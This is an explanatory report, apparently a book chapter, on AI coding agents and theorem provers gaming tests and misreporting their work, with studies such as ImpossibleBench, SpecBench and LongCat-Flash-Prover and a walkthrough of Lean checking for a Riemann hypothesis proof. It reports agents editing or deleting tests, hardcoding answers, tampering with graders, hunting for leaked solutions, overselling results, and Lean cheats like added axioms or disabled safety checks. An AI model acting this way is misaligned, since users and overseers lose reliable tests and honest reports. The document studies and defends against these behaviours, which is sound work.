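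## Gaming tests and misreporting results

Most software has neither a formal specification nor a proof. People accept it because it passes tests and because whoever wrote it says it works. If an agent wrote it, people are relying on premise 4, that the tests represent all the required behaviour and that the agent's report matches what it did.

### Forms of test gaming

The crudest method is to store the answers. Suppose the visible tests for the sorting task are the six possible orderings of 1, 2, 3. A program that ignores its input and always returns 1, 2, 3 passes all six. To pass more varied tests, the program would need a table of inputs and outputs, but it still wouldn't sort anything.

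An agent can also *fit* its code to the visible tests, so that the program does some real work but only as much as it needs to pass them. Suppose a sorting program goes through the list once from left to right, swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order. It turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, but it turns both 2, 3, 1 and 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3, so two tests fail. The agent adds a second pass, and all six tests succeed. The program now sorts every list of three numbers, even those not in the tests, but it turns 4, 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3, 4.

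Fitted code is harder to judge than stored answers. The agent added the second pass to satisfy the tests, but a person who had thought only about short lists might write the same program in good faith. As with any partial result, it matters whether the agent tells the user about the limit.

Some agents edit a test's expected output or delete a failing test instead of fixing the program. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that raised their scores by modifying tests or scoring code, and others that obtained an existing implementation of what they were supposed to write.

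Looking up an answer, like reading the existing proof in Phan and colleagues' example, is cheating only if the AI was supposed to derive it. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves an evaluation task using information that the designers didn't intend it to have and that wouldn't be available in the situation the task imitates.

An agent can misreport its work, for example by claiming that tests passed when it never ran them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes Thaman's finding that in 72% of cheating episodes, the model explicitly justified the shortcut in its reasoning.

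### Why 50 tests stop an accident but not a cheat

By Amrollahi and colleagues' formula, a program that fails on a share d of all inputs passes n independent random tests with probability

(1 − d)ⁿ.

For d = 0.1 and n = 50, this is 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, so fifty tests would catch about 199 in 200 programs with a fault of that size.

The calculation assumes that the faults are unrelated to the choice of tests, which is reasonable for an accidental bug. But an agent that reads the 50 tests and writes a program to fit them will pass all 50, whether the program fails on a tenth of other inputs or on nearly all of them. Adding visible tests does little against stored answers, because the program can store 5,000 answers in a longer table.

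An agent can also arrive at such a program without planning to. Suppose it makes 200 independent attempts, each with a fault that shows on a tenth of inputs, and keeps one that passes. Each attempt passes by luck with probability 0.00515, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.00515)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Hidden tests make the original calculation valid again, as long as nobody uses their results to choose among the attempts. The tests also need to include inputs on which faulty code would fail. The two-pass sort would pass any number of hidden tests on lists of three items. But it correctly sorts only 13,122 of the 3,628,800 possible orderings of ten different numbers, or 0.36%, so a single hidden test on a random ordering would almost always expose it.

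### ImpossibleBench

Counting cheats usually means judging programs one by one. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided most of this work by giving agents tests that no honest program could pass. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software projects, and 103 shorter algorithmic problems from LiveCodeBench. A language model then altered the tests in one of two ways:

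- A *one-off* change replaces one expected output with a wrong one. In the sorting task, a test might require 1, 3, 2 for the input 3, 1, 2.
- A *conflicting* change keeps the correct test and adds another that requires a different output for the same input.

For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues discarded altered tests that the official fix or the unchanged program could pass. The main instructions banned changes to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. Any agent that passed had therefore broken the instructions, so the cheating rate is the pass rate.

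GPT-5, the most capable model tested, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Passes were counted as cheating regardless of what the agents disclosed, so the count may include some that an agent openly explained.

Agents cheated by editing tests, writing special cases for them, making the program's answers depend on earlier calls, or changing how the program compares values. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used each of these methods in more than 14% of their cheats on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Anthropic's Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats. Making test files read-only would therefore stop most of their cheating, but much less of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3.

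Some of the resulting code looks like sensible engineering. One task was to replace outdated setting names in the web framework Django with new ones, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the outdated name priority and justified it as "backward compatibility".

The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% under the strict ones, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest version told agents to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which is impossible on these problems, so it seems harsh to count every pass under that version as cheating. But both models also exceeded 85% when the instructions asked only for a program that followed the specification and left the tests alone.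 Wording mattered less on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where looser instructions raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%. In a later experiment, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round.

Zhong and colleagues also let agents give up by submitting a short request for human help, which ended the task. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The OpenAI models evidently did much of their cheating because the setup kept prompting them for another submission. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate across all models from 33% to 38%, but also helped them solve more of the original, possible tasks.

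Hiding the tests reduced passes on the impossible tasks to nearly zero. It also lowered scores on the original tasks, because honest agents use visible tests to find their own mistakes.

### The gap between visible and hidden tests

Unlike ImpossibleBench, which measures what agents do when honest work can't succeed, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that can be solved honestly. It measures how much one can infer about a program from a perfect score on visible tests. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each task has a reference program that passes all the visible and hidden tests.

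The visible tests check features separately and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. A hidden test might do all three in one query, which the specification already requires. Zhao and colleagues define the gap as

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates also grew with the size of the reference program. Its 90th percentile, the value that nine runs in ten stay below, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code (the paper's abstract gives 28). On that trend, it would rise by about 50 points between the smallest and largest tasks. However, size accounts for only about a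 fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000.

The most blatant case involved a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. OpenAI's coding agent Codex produced a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test program to its expected output. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded the real compiler because it kept the candidate with the best score on the visible tests, which was the table.

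Deliberate tricks like this were rare. Far more often, agents wrote parts that worked separately but not together. On the database task, they typically wrote separate code for joining, grouping and filtering, and the grouping code couldn't find columns added by a join. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say that this agent wasn't deliberately gaming the tests, yet they call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results a "reward hacking gap". That name is too broad, because an honest programmer could make the same mistake by never testing a combined query. The gap is better read as a measure of how far visible tests overstate a program's quality, whatever the reason.

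Another C compiler's results on SpecBench support this reading. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the compiler's 186,000 lines under continuous human supervision, using a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. In nearly all the failures, it accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters. The standard suite had contained only valid programs, so this fault could go undetected without any cheating.

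Adding more visible tests helped only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler task grew by 25 points. More attempts didn't reliably close the gap either. In an earlier experiment included in the paper, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The share of cases in which the visible measure improved without any gain in real use rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

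### Searching for an answer that cannot leak

An agent can come across a published answer by accident, for instance in a newer copy of the software left on the machine. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, built an environment that prevented this, gave models unseen problems from real software projects, and recorded whether they looked for the answer anyway. Nearly every model did, searching the project's history for the official fix, then the version-control system's underlying data, and then the rest of the machine for newer source code or hidden tests.

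None of these attempts could succeed, so an evaluator who counted only false passes would have recorded none. Gui argues that the models learned the habit in training environments where answers did leak. The persistence of the searches fits that explanation but doesn't rule out the simpler one that a capable agent stuck on a problem looks everywhere for help.

The attempts in Gui's environment were concentrated on the hardest problems. In ImpossibleBench, however, Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. The two results are compatible. An agent in Gui's environment can solve an easy problem honestly, so it has no reason to search. In ImpossibleBench, honest work never passes, and on a complicated project an agent has to understand a good deal of code even to cheat.

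### Gray Swan's comparison of models

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models, and each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives more of the design: the scenarios come from 11 environments, with five runs of each. Some of the scores are:

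| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Running 25 scenarios five times each gives 125 runs, so a score of 0.8% is about one run. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences near the top of the table therefore mean little, but chance can't explain the difference between 4% and 60%. The developer's name is also a poor guide to a model's score, since two of Google's models scored 8.0% and 62.8%.

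Gray Swan's definition of cheating goes beyond tests to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This was certainly a failure, but users can't tell from the overall score whether an agent will store test answers.

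### Misreported success in real sessions

All these results come from tasks that researchers set. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) instead covers 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own work. Just under 5,000 came from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions from open-source developers, and the rest from Transluce, the research lab that ran the study.

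One of the behaviours Zhang measured was *overselling*, where an agent makes its work sound more complete or better checked than the session suggests. The team read individual sessions and wrote a description of the behaviour. Claude Fable expanded the description into a rubric with a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples, which the team revised by hand. A language model then applied the rubric to each session. A case counted as severe if the overselling was blatant and persistent, there was evidence of malicious intent, or the agent's actions had serious consequences.

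The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions, or about 86, and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at Transluce. In one SWE-chat session, an agent was asked to convert a set of tests to a new format and removed one that kept failing. It mentioned the removal in its reasoning, but in its summary to the user it wrote "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick beside it. Rerunning the remaining tests would not have revealed the problem.

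Transluce's much lower rate could reflect different users, tasks or models. Zhang warns against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. The figures also exclude less severe overselling, which is probably more common.

Asking an agent what it did is not a reliable way to find out. When the UK AI Security Institute questioned models that had cheated on its cybersecurity evaluations, the models often failed to admit it, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

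Public complaints suggest that test tampering also happens outside experiments, but they don't show how often. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported online, and an automatic classifier labelled 45 of them as test tampering. Nobody has verified the reports, and the collection doesn't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

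### Why the rates cannot be compared

Estimates of cheating on the same benchmark can differ by a factor of a hundred. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites two earlier audits of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and the other audit found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 tasks and found it in 37.1% of successful runs.

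Part of the difference arises because auditors divide by different totals. Kouremetis's models passed 41.5% of the time on average, and 26.1% of the time without cheating. Passes obtained by cheating therefore made up 15.4% of all runs (41.5 − 26.1) and about 37.1% of passes (15.4/41.5). Neither figure includes runs in which the agent cheated but still failed. The auditor's tools also matter. NIST cautions that its figures cover what its tool detected in old logs and don't measure how often any model cheats.

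The main studies in this section differ in much the same way:

| Source | What counts | Out of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing tests that contradict the specification | Runs on conflicting SWE-bench tasks | 54% for GPT-5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Visible pass rate minus hidden pass rate | Tests within one program | Up to 100 points |
| Gray Swan | Cheating in a broad sense | Runs, averaged over scenarios | 0.8 to 62.8% in the table above |
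| Zhang | Severe overselling | Real sessions | 1.8% and 0.1% |

A 54-point gap in SpecBench doesn't mean that 54% of runs involved cheating, and there may have been no cheating at all. A session is also a larger unit than a run. *SWE-chat* averages more than ten user prompts per session, so 1.8% of sessions would be a smaller share of individual requests.

Even the ranking of models can change with the tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same score on Gray Swan's benchmark. But *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post by a researcher who was building another benchmark, reports cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5. These results are quick and tentative, but they are a reason not to choose a model based on a single ranking.

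### Do tempting tasks exaggerate the problem?

A sceptic could object that researchers design these tasks to tempt agents to cheat. Most users don't write tests that contradict their own specification, so a 54% cheating rate on such tasks would be weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary programming.

The objection is right that these rates are not everyday rates. If honest work can't pass the tests in 1% of a user's tasks, and the agent cheats on 54% of those, they add only about 0.5 percentage points to the everyday rate of cheating. Zhang's figures from real sessions are also low, and deliberate tricks were rare in SpecBench, where the tests were sound.

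Agents also cheat on tasks that nobody designed as traps. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) designed its evaluations to measure cybersecurity skill and did not prompt any model to cheat. According to Axios, every model tried to cheat in at least some runs, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. UK AISI treats its results as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may have missed cases.

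Tempting tasks can also understate how much a model cheats in ordinary work if the model recognises them as tests and behaves better. When peralice added a line to one such task telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. On an ordinary benchmark task with a flawed scorer, peralice found that Fable 5.2 did exploit the flaw.

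An everyday average also mixes many easy requests with a few hard ones. Someone who asks for a small sorting function can reasonably expect an honest one, since writing it is easier than faking it. But a user who leaves an agent alone overnight with a compiler to write and a list of failing tests has unintentionally given it a tempting task. For that user, the rates from the tempting tasks may be more accurate than Zhang's 1.8%.

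## Whether the checker's verdict can be trusted

Suppose an agent submits a proof of the sorting theorem exactly as the user stated it, with no hidden assumptions, and the specification expresses what the user meant. The checker could still mistakenly accept the proof even if it is invalid. Premise 5 rules this out by assumption, but checkers have bugs like any other software.

### The trusted base

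The *trusted base* is everything that has to work correctly for a verdict to mean anything. The kernel is only one part of it. For a Lean proof of the sorting theorem, the trusted base usually includes:

- the front end, which turns the text of the file into a formal statement and a proof term
- the kernel, and the logic whose rules it applies
- the compiler and runtime behind the kernel, and the computer it runs on
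- the script that starts Lean, reads its output and records the theorem as proved or not

A check can end in acceptance, rejection or no answer at all, for example because the computer ran out of memory. The script that records the result is easy to overlook, but a badly written one might record a crash as a success. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs many kernels on a shared set of test proofs. According to Lean's *Checker "nanoda"* page, the site reports every failure of the nanoda kernel as a rejection, whatever the cause, which is safer than reporting a crash as a success.

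Mathematicians have less reason to worry about the logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translated ordinary set theory into a close relative of Lean's logic, and translated that logic back into set theory with some extra axioms. A contradiction in that logic would therefore imply one in the strengthened set theory.

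### A fault outside the kernel

In 2025 a software fault let a few incomplete proofs by the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 pass as complete. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report at least three, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) located the fault in Lean's front end and noted that DeepSeek's team seemed to have relied on a single tool to judge whether proofs were correct. Lean's developers have since fixed the fault. DeepSeek also revised its paper, and *Prover Agent*, a 2025 paper on a rival system, took its comparison figures from the corrected version.

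Bodla and Yang also ran three provers themselves and found accepted proofs of this kind, all from one DeepSeek model on PutnamBench. On 200 physics problems, the same model produced the suspicious pattern for only one problem, and none of the attempts with that pattern compiled.

### Checking in a clean environment

Building a Lean file runs code, because tactics are programs and authors can write their own. The Lean Language Reference warns that a determined attacker's library can take over the computer that builds it, after which checks run on that computer provide little assurance. The manual therefore separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. This is a precaution and implies nothing about any particular model's motives.

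The defence is to build the file in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits what a program can read or change, then export the finished proof as plain data, which can't run code, and check it outside the sandbox. This can fail if someone has already compiled the submission on the same computer, because the submission could have altered the files the checker relies on.

Large proofs take a lot of computing power to check. According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena, Anthropic asked the blog's writer to look at its 13 million lines of Lean on Fermat's Last Theorem. The writer tried to compile them in a sandbox, quickly ran out of memory, and declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

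Evaluators who run tests in a separate container get similar protection, as long as they use the original test files.

### Comparing the statement with a trusted copy

A clean environment doesn't reveal whether the agent proved the right theorem. Lean's developers built a tool for this, and Lean's *Comparator* page explains how it works. The user writes a *challenge* file containing the theorem with "sorry" in place of the proof. The agent submits a *solution* file containing the same theorem with a proof. Comparator then

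1. builds each file in a sandbox and exports the result as data,
2. checks that the statement, and every definition it relies on directly or indirectly, is the same in both exports,
3. checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms,
4. has the kernel check the exported proof, with the option of adding other kernels.

In the sorting task, the second step would catch an agent that kept the theorem's wording but redefined count(v, y) as 1 or 0. It would also catch conditions an agent had attached to the theorem earlier in the file. Comparator would not catch a mistake in the challenge file itself, because it treats that file as correct.

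Some tasks leave a definition for the agent to fill in, such as the sorting function. Comparator checks the definition's name, type and axioms, but not whether it is what the user had in mind. For sorting this is enough, because the specification allows only one output for each input. But if the task is to decide whether a conjecture is true, and the answer is left as a definition, an agent could give the conjecture itself as the answer and trivially prove the two equivalent. Comparator's documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a task leaves a definition open.

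Once someone has written the challenge file, the comparison requires no human help, so it can be run routinely. Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers uses Comparator to verify each submitted solution.

### Checking with several kernels

To guard against faults in the kernel, users can run several kernels on the same proof. Lean now comes with the official kernel and four others: nanoda and con-ron, written in Rust, and lean4lean and con-leche, written in Lean.

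If each of two kernels wrongly accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their faults were unrelated, both would accept the same false proof with probability

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. As with random tests, this calculation works for accidents. An attacker can look for a fault in each kernel and write a proof that uses both. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) and later notes by Lean's developers, people found faults in Lean's kernel and in nanoda in 2026, one of them showed that a single false proof could pass both, and the developers fixed the faults.

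Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second kernels are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. Rechecking also requires the proof assistant to store complete proofs, which use a lot of memory. Isabelle and its relatives don't need to store proofs, because their programming language ensures that only the kernel's rules can create a theorem.

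The record so far is thin, as Paulson says. But the second kernel, nanoda, did not share the fault in Lean's kernel, so it would have rejected a false proof that used only that fault. The attacker at least had to find a second fault. Stored proofs also let strangers check a result without running any of its author's code, which matters more when the author is an AI system.

Con-leche is more than an additional kernel, because it comes with a proof of its own correctness. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof establishes that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they have a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation in which they all hold. A false claim such as 0 = 1 has no such model, so con-leche's algorithm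 can't accept a proof of it.

This guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent and that Lean compiles and runs con-leche correctly. Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, addresses the second assumption. Breitner used AI to write the translation, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that it follows the same algorithm. A compiler fault would have to affect Lean and Rust in the same way for both checkers to give the same wrong verdict.

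There is some circularity, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and a fault in that kernel could in principle have let through a bad proof. But the proof would have had to hit the fault by accident, or Claude would have had to exploit the fault deliberately. Anyone can also recheck the proof with the other kernels.

### Whether AI systems attack checkers

As AI-written proofs got bigger, people worried that an agent might look for a fault in the kernel instead of doing a hard proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote on 3 December that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit faults in Lean unless someone had asked it to. The apparent exceptions were publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky. Ammanamanchi and colleagues are more pessimistic about provers trained by reinforcement learning, which they expect to find and exploit any loophole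 that raises their reward. They cite the DeepSeek proofs as an example.

These views can be reconciled, because Breitner is describing agents that decide to search for a fault, and a prover in training can learn to exploit one without deciding to. If one of its attempts happens to trigger a fault and the checker accepts it, training reinforces that attempt just as it would a real proof. The DeepSeek model's use of the trick looks more like a habit learned this way than a plan, because the trick succeeded almost only on the benchmark where the model's developers had already documented it.

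Breitner's observation is reassuring about kernels, which are the hardest part of the trusted base to fool. It is much less reassuring about the scripts and graders around them, and agents have already exploited a faulty grader. An evaluator who uses five kernels and one hastily written script should probably have spent more of that effort on the script.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

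The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that it came with a four-page note and no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, divided into 175,187 modules. Mathematicians had no written argument to read, so for the time being trust in the proof depended entirely on the checks.

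Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of them that day and published the results. The release has five main theorems: the Riemann hypothesis, and four more that include the corresponding claim for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of relatives of the zeta function. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gave these results as of 22:05 UTC:

| Check | Result on 20 November | What it established |
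|---|---|---|
| Compile every module | No errors | The release was complete and Lean could build it |
| List the axioms of the five theorems | Only the three standard ones | No placeholders or added axioms |
| Compare 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical, byte for byte | Nobody had altered the library's definitions |
| Run every compiled module through Lean's kernel again | All 175,187 accepted | No theorem had bypassed the kernel during the build |
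| Check the exported proof with nanoda | Accepted in about 28 minutes | A separately written kernel agreed |
| Check the exported proof with con-leche | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds | A verified kernel agreed on all 1,468,418 declarations |
| Compare the statements using con-leche | All five matched | The release proved the theorems in the challenge file |
| Check the compiled modules with lean4lean | All 175,187 accepted | Another kernel agreed, without using the export |

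Lean4lean reached its limit on computing steps in five modules, which passed after Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined to check the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. The con-leche result in the table comes from a newer version. Sutherland's table distinguishes declining from rejecting, which a script that recorded only "yes" or "no" could not do.

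The full Comparator run and the check of the exported proof by Lean's own kernel, in a standard and a stricter form, were still running that evening. These kernels use only one processor thread, while con-leche used 64. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Lean's official kernel and con-ron had both accepted the exported proof. Comparator had confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. By then dozens of people had compiled the release and obtained the same exported file.

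The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof and certified that it met four criteria taken from Xena's post the previous week: the formal statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. The checkers all worked on exported data, so code hidden in the Lean files could not interfere.

Claude helped with the proof, con-leche and Sutherland's checks, which he ran with Claude Code. This is less worrying because the result doesn't depend on any one of them. Other people wrote nanoda, lean4lean and Lean's official kernel, and anyone with enough memory can download the exported proof and repeat the checks. Most of the checks used the same exporter, which writes out both the challenge and the solution. To cause a false match, it would have had to distort the statement in the same way in both files.

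Proofs may soon become too large for these methods. The exported Riemann proof is 61.6 gigabytes unpacked. De Moura mentions another Lean project of more than 50 million lines, and proposals for libraries of over a billion. The current practice of exporting and rechecking a whole project does not scale that far, so Lean's developers are working on more compact files and on kernels that recheck only what has changed.

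### What was left for people to read

None of these checks shows that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. For that, someone had to read Mathlib's definition, which amounts to one sentence. For every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, and s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = 1/2,

where ζ is the zeta function and Re(s) is the real part of s. The condition with n excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians have long known to be zeros and which the hypothesis does not cover. Without it the statement would be false. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1 on paper, but Lean has to assign it one.

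A reader also has to trust the definition of ζ. Loeffler and Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) how they added it to Mathlib, together with the formal statement of the hypothesis. Their paper appeared more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the definition to make this proof easier. They also proved familiar facts about ζ, such as ζ(2) = π²/6 and Euler's product formula, which links it to the primes. These facts test the definition much as examples test a sorting specification, since a faulty definition would probably have failed at least one of them.

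The statements about Dirichlet L-functions needed a fresh reading because three of them come from the release itself, not Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a page that goes through the statements clause by clause, found that two of the three use a strict inequality to exclude genuine zeros, including a column of them with real part 0. Those zeros do not have real part 1/2, so the statements would be false without the inequality, though an auditor could easily mistake it for a weakening of the claim.

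All the statements together come to about twenty lines. Nobody had to read the other 17 million to know that the theorem was true, because the kernels had checked every lemma and the result could not rest on a false one. An AI-written definition inside the proof might have had a misleading name or an odd meaning, which could make the argument harder to understand. It could not change what was proved, because the statement of the Riemann hypothesis uses only Mathlib's definitions. Mathematicians who want to know why the hypothesis is true still have to read much of the proof.

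Most of this advantage came from Mathlib, which already had the right definitions. Xena contrasts this with the company Axiom's AI-generated formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This carries some weight because a wrong definition of one of these groups would probably leave the real group off the list and make the theorem false. But if the definition of a simple group wrongly excluded some groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, and every kernel would accept the proof.

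## Why shortcuts appear and spread from one cycle to the next

When training rewards every accepted solution, an accepted cheat gets the same reward as an honest solution. This does little harm on easy tasks, because a capable model solves them honestly far more often than it finds a trick. It does more harm on hard tasks, and more still when people reuse accepted work, because an undetected cheat from one cycle can become a training example, a library lemma or a model answer in the next.

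### Why hard tasks favour the cheat

The GRPO weight from earlier, (r − μ)/σ, depends on how many of the other attempts pass. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at an easy sorting task and 12 pass, one of them a cheat. Then μ = 0.75 and σ ≈ 0.43, and the cheat gets a weight of about +0.6, like every honest pass. Now suppose the task is so hard that all 15 honest attempts fail and only the cheat passes. Then μ ≈ 0.06 and σ ≈ 0.24, and the cheat gets about +3.9. Without the cheat, all 16 rewards would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task. (A rare honest solution would also get +3.9, which is why the method can teach hard tasks at all.)

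Acceptance can therefore rise while the work gets worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a simple identity:

c = p(1 − q),

where p is the share of answers the checker accepts, q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and c is the share of all answers that are accepted and correct. If training moves p from 40% to 60% and q from 50% to 80%, c falls from 20% to 12%. In the paper's experiments, when half the accepted answers were wrong at the start, average acceptance rose and correctness fell throughout the recorded training. When only a tenth were wrong, both rose. A few accepted cheats don't necessarily ruin a training run, then, at least not quickly.

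Trained models also cheat more when the task is harder. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave five models three puzzles at five levels of difficulty, along with a bug they could exploit and a hidden file containing the solution. For example, they made the word game Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses. For most models and puzzles, cheating rose steadily with difficulty. Threats made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less when the instructions said a model would be replaced if it lost. The prospect of losing without cheating seems to matter more than the stakes stated in the instructions, although the individual rates are rough because each setting had only ten runs.

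### A pass rate that rose too fast

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* describes how this happened to a prover that the Chinese company Meituan was training. Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, the share of training problems it solved rose sharply. The developers investigated and found that their checks, based on public evaluation tools, confirmed only that a file compiled and that the target theorem's wording was intact. The model had learned to cheat by editing other parts of the file.

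The developers sorted the cheats into nine patterns, which fall under three of the five premises:

| Premise that fails | Patterns |
|---|---|
| 1. The checker examined the claim the user set | Swapping the theorem for a trivial one; redefining a concept it uses; altering a definition supplied with the problem; overriding the standard meaning of a relation such as divisibility |
| 2. The proof assumes nothing that needed proof | Adding an axiom; adding contradictory conditions ahead of the theorem |
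| 5. The checker's verdict is right | Ending the check early; altering how Lean reads or processes the file; switching off a safety check |

Some patterns could go in two rows, because changing how Lean reads a file can also change what the theorem means. Premises 3 and 4 don't appear because the developers supplied the statements and the tasks had no tests.

In response, the developers wrote a program that converts a Lean file into a tree of its parts and compares this with the original problem, looking for parts that don't belong. They added this structure check to the reward, went back to step 80 and resumed training. Then they ran both versions of the model on 1,024 training problems:

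| Checks passed | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Compiles and keeps the theorem | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Also passes the structure check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

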